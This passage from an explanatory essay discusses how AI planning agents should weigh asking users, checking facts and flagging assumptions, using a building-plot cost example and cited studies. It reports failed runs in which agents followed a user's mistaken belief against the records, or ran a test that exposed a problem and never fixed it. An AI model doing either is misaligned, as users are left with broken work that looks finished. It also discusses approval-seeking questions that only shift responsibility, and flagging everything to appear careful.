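The version that only added questions to the user achieved over 70% of the full improvement, although only about a tenth of the uncertain steps concerned the user. One likely reason is that the agent already looks up many facts with its ordinary tools, while a preference the user never stated stays unknown until the agent asks. Counting the gaps of each kind is therefore a poor way to decide which kind of question to add.

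With a stronger agent, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the system raised success from 37.1% to 48.2%. Success was still 46.9% when an untrained model wrote the questions, so the special training added only 1.3 points. Most of the improvement came from adding questions and checks at the right steps.

### When in a task to ask

The same experiments give some evidence about timing. In one series, Li and colleagues limited the system to a fixed number of checks for gaps, after which the agent continued alone. In another, the system checked at regular intervals throughout the task.

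| When the system looked for gaps | Average success |
|---|---|
| Up to 2 times | 21.7% |
| Up to 4 times | 25.8% |
| Up to 16 times | 29.4% |
| Every step, no limit | 28.2% |
| Every fourth step | 23.0% |
| Every eighth step | 19.6% |

A limited system presumably used up its allowance at the start. A system that looked on every fourth step took about 24 steps per task, so it had about six opportunities to look, yet it did worse than a system with four opportunities at the beginning. Looking early seems to help more than spreading the same effort over the task. But the differences come to only a few tasks, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of early questions and early lookups.

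Uncertainty about the user's goal dropped mostly in the first few steps, while uncertainty about the world declined gradually over the first sixteen. This pattern fits an agent that settles the goal with the user early and keeps checking facts as it works.

A planner can't settle everything at the start, because some gaps appear only once the work begins, as in Trinh and colleagues' database tasks. It should therefore ask as soon as a gap appears, and at the latest before the first step that depends on the answer and is hard to undo. For example, it should ask the owner of the plot about the cellar before anyone orders a survey, since a cellar changes how deep the surveyors need to look, but it can ask about the color of the front door months later.

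### The costs of asking

Every question takes somebody's attention. If we count each answer as a loss of 0.1 to the owner of the plot, 46 questions cancel the 4.6 that the survey saves. Questions can also hinder the agent. When Deng and colleagues forced their system to ask more and more questions, its success rate rose from about 15% to over 21%, then leveled off or fell. They suggest that redundant exchanges distract the agent.

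This is a good argument against asking indiscriminately, but selective questions did better in the same study. Averaged over the five agents, an untrained questioner asked 2.6 questions per task, and the success rate was slightly lower than with no questions. The trained questioner asked less than half as many and raised the success rate. The customers were simulated, so these figures measure wasted steps and failed tasks but not the irritation real people would feel.

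People may also not know the answer, or may get it wrong. Liu and colleagues examined 100 real coding sessions and found that 56% of the opening instructions left out requirements that later proved necessary. Of the useful requirements that users added later, 52% could have been inferred from the project without waiting for the user's next message.

They also built 64 tasks in which the user doesn't know most of the requirements or is wrong about them, but the agent can find them all in the project. When given full instructions, eight leading models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 61% to 83% of the tasks. With the user's partial instructions, their first-attempt success rates were 53 to 67 percentage points lower. The agents could question the user, but the user often couldn't give useful answers.

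So the planner has to choose its source carefully and treat a person's answer as a measurement that can be wrong. If the owner's opinion about the ground is right 60% of the time, it is worth no more than a drill with the same accuracy, and on this plot such a drill is worth nothing. Checking isn't enough either if the agent ignores the result. Liu and colleagues examined 100 failed runs and found 10 in which the agent followed the user's mistaken belief despite records that contradicted it. In another 21, the agent ran a test that showed the problem but never fixed it.

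Some measurements damage the thing they measure. A pit dug to inspect the soil can loosen the ground where a footing will stand, and a drill can hit a water main. The proof that information never has negative value doesn't cover these cases.

A planner can account for many risky checks by adding the expected damage to the price. If the drill has a 1% chance of hitting a main and the repair costs 100, the survey costs 2 instead of 1, which is still less than its value of 5.6. Above a 4.6% chance, the builder should drive piles without surveying, provided that driving piles doesn't carry the same risk. Software agents can often avoid the risk entirely. In Li and colleagues' system, the part that checks facts may only use tools that read data, so a check can't change a reservation.

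A question can also shift responsibility without producing any information. Suppose the planner asks the owner, "Shall I go ahead with shallow footings?" and the owner says yes. If the building sinks, there will be a record that the owner approved the plan, but nobody will have learned anything about the ground beforehand. Users approve nearly all permission requests, so a "yes" is weak evidence that anyone considered the risk.

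The planner can fix this by stating the missing fact in the question. It could write: "Nobody has surveyed the ground. Compared with piles, footings save 8 if it is firm and cost 32 more if it is soft. A survey costs 1. Should we order one?" The owner still decides, but now has the information to do so. Before asking any question, the planner can check whether the person could give an answer that would change the plan, and whether they have some basis for giving it.

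### Flagged assumptions and their readers

Flagging an assumption avoids most of these drawbacks. Work continues, nobody has to reply, and a contractor or another AI system that takes over the plan can see which facts are guesses. It suits the many small choices in a plan that are easy to reverse, such as the position of a garden path.

But the flag only helps if somebody acts on it. Suppose the planner designs footings and notes that nobody has checked the ground. If the builder reads the note and orders a survey, the expected cost is 13.4. If the builder ignores it and pours the footings, the expected cost is 22, exactly as it would be without the note. When the builder acts on the note with probability $r$, the expected cost is

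$$22-8.6\,r.$$

Driving piles costs 18 and needs no note, so the flagged assumption is the better choice only if $r$, the probability that the builder responds to the note, is above about 0.47.

Long lists make that unlikely. If the plan comes with forty assumptions and the builder has time to check only five, chosen at random, then $r$ is one eighth and the expected cost is 20.9. The note about the ground then saves only about an eighth of what it could have. A planner that flags everything may look more careful than one that flags only the three assumptions that matter, but it leaves the builder to find those three.

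Song and colleagues used language models as users, so their results can't show how people would treat such notes. Their label applies when the agent identifies an assumption, a placeholder or some uncertainty, so a passing "subject to ground conditions" might well count as much as a warning that includes a price.

A shorter list would help. The planner can use Dewar and colleagues' test of whether an assumption matters to the plan, which removes the brick sizes from the list and keeps the ground. The planner can then start with the assumptions that would be most expensive to get wrong and state, for each one, what happens if it is wrong, how to check it, and by when. For the plot, the first entry would read: "We assume the ground is firm, but nobody has checked. If it is soft, repairs will cost 40. A survey costs 1 and must happen before the concrete arrives."
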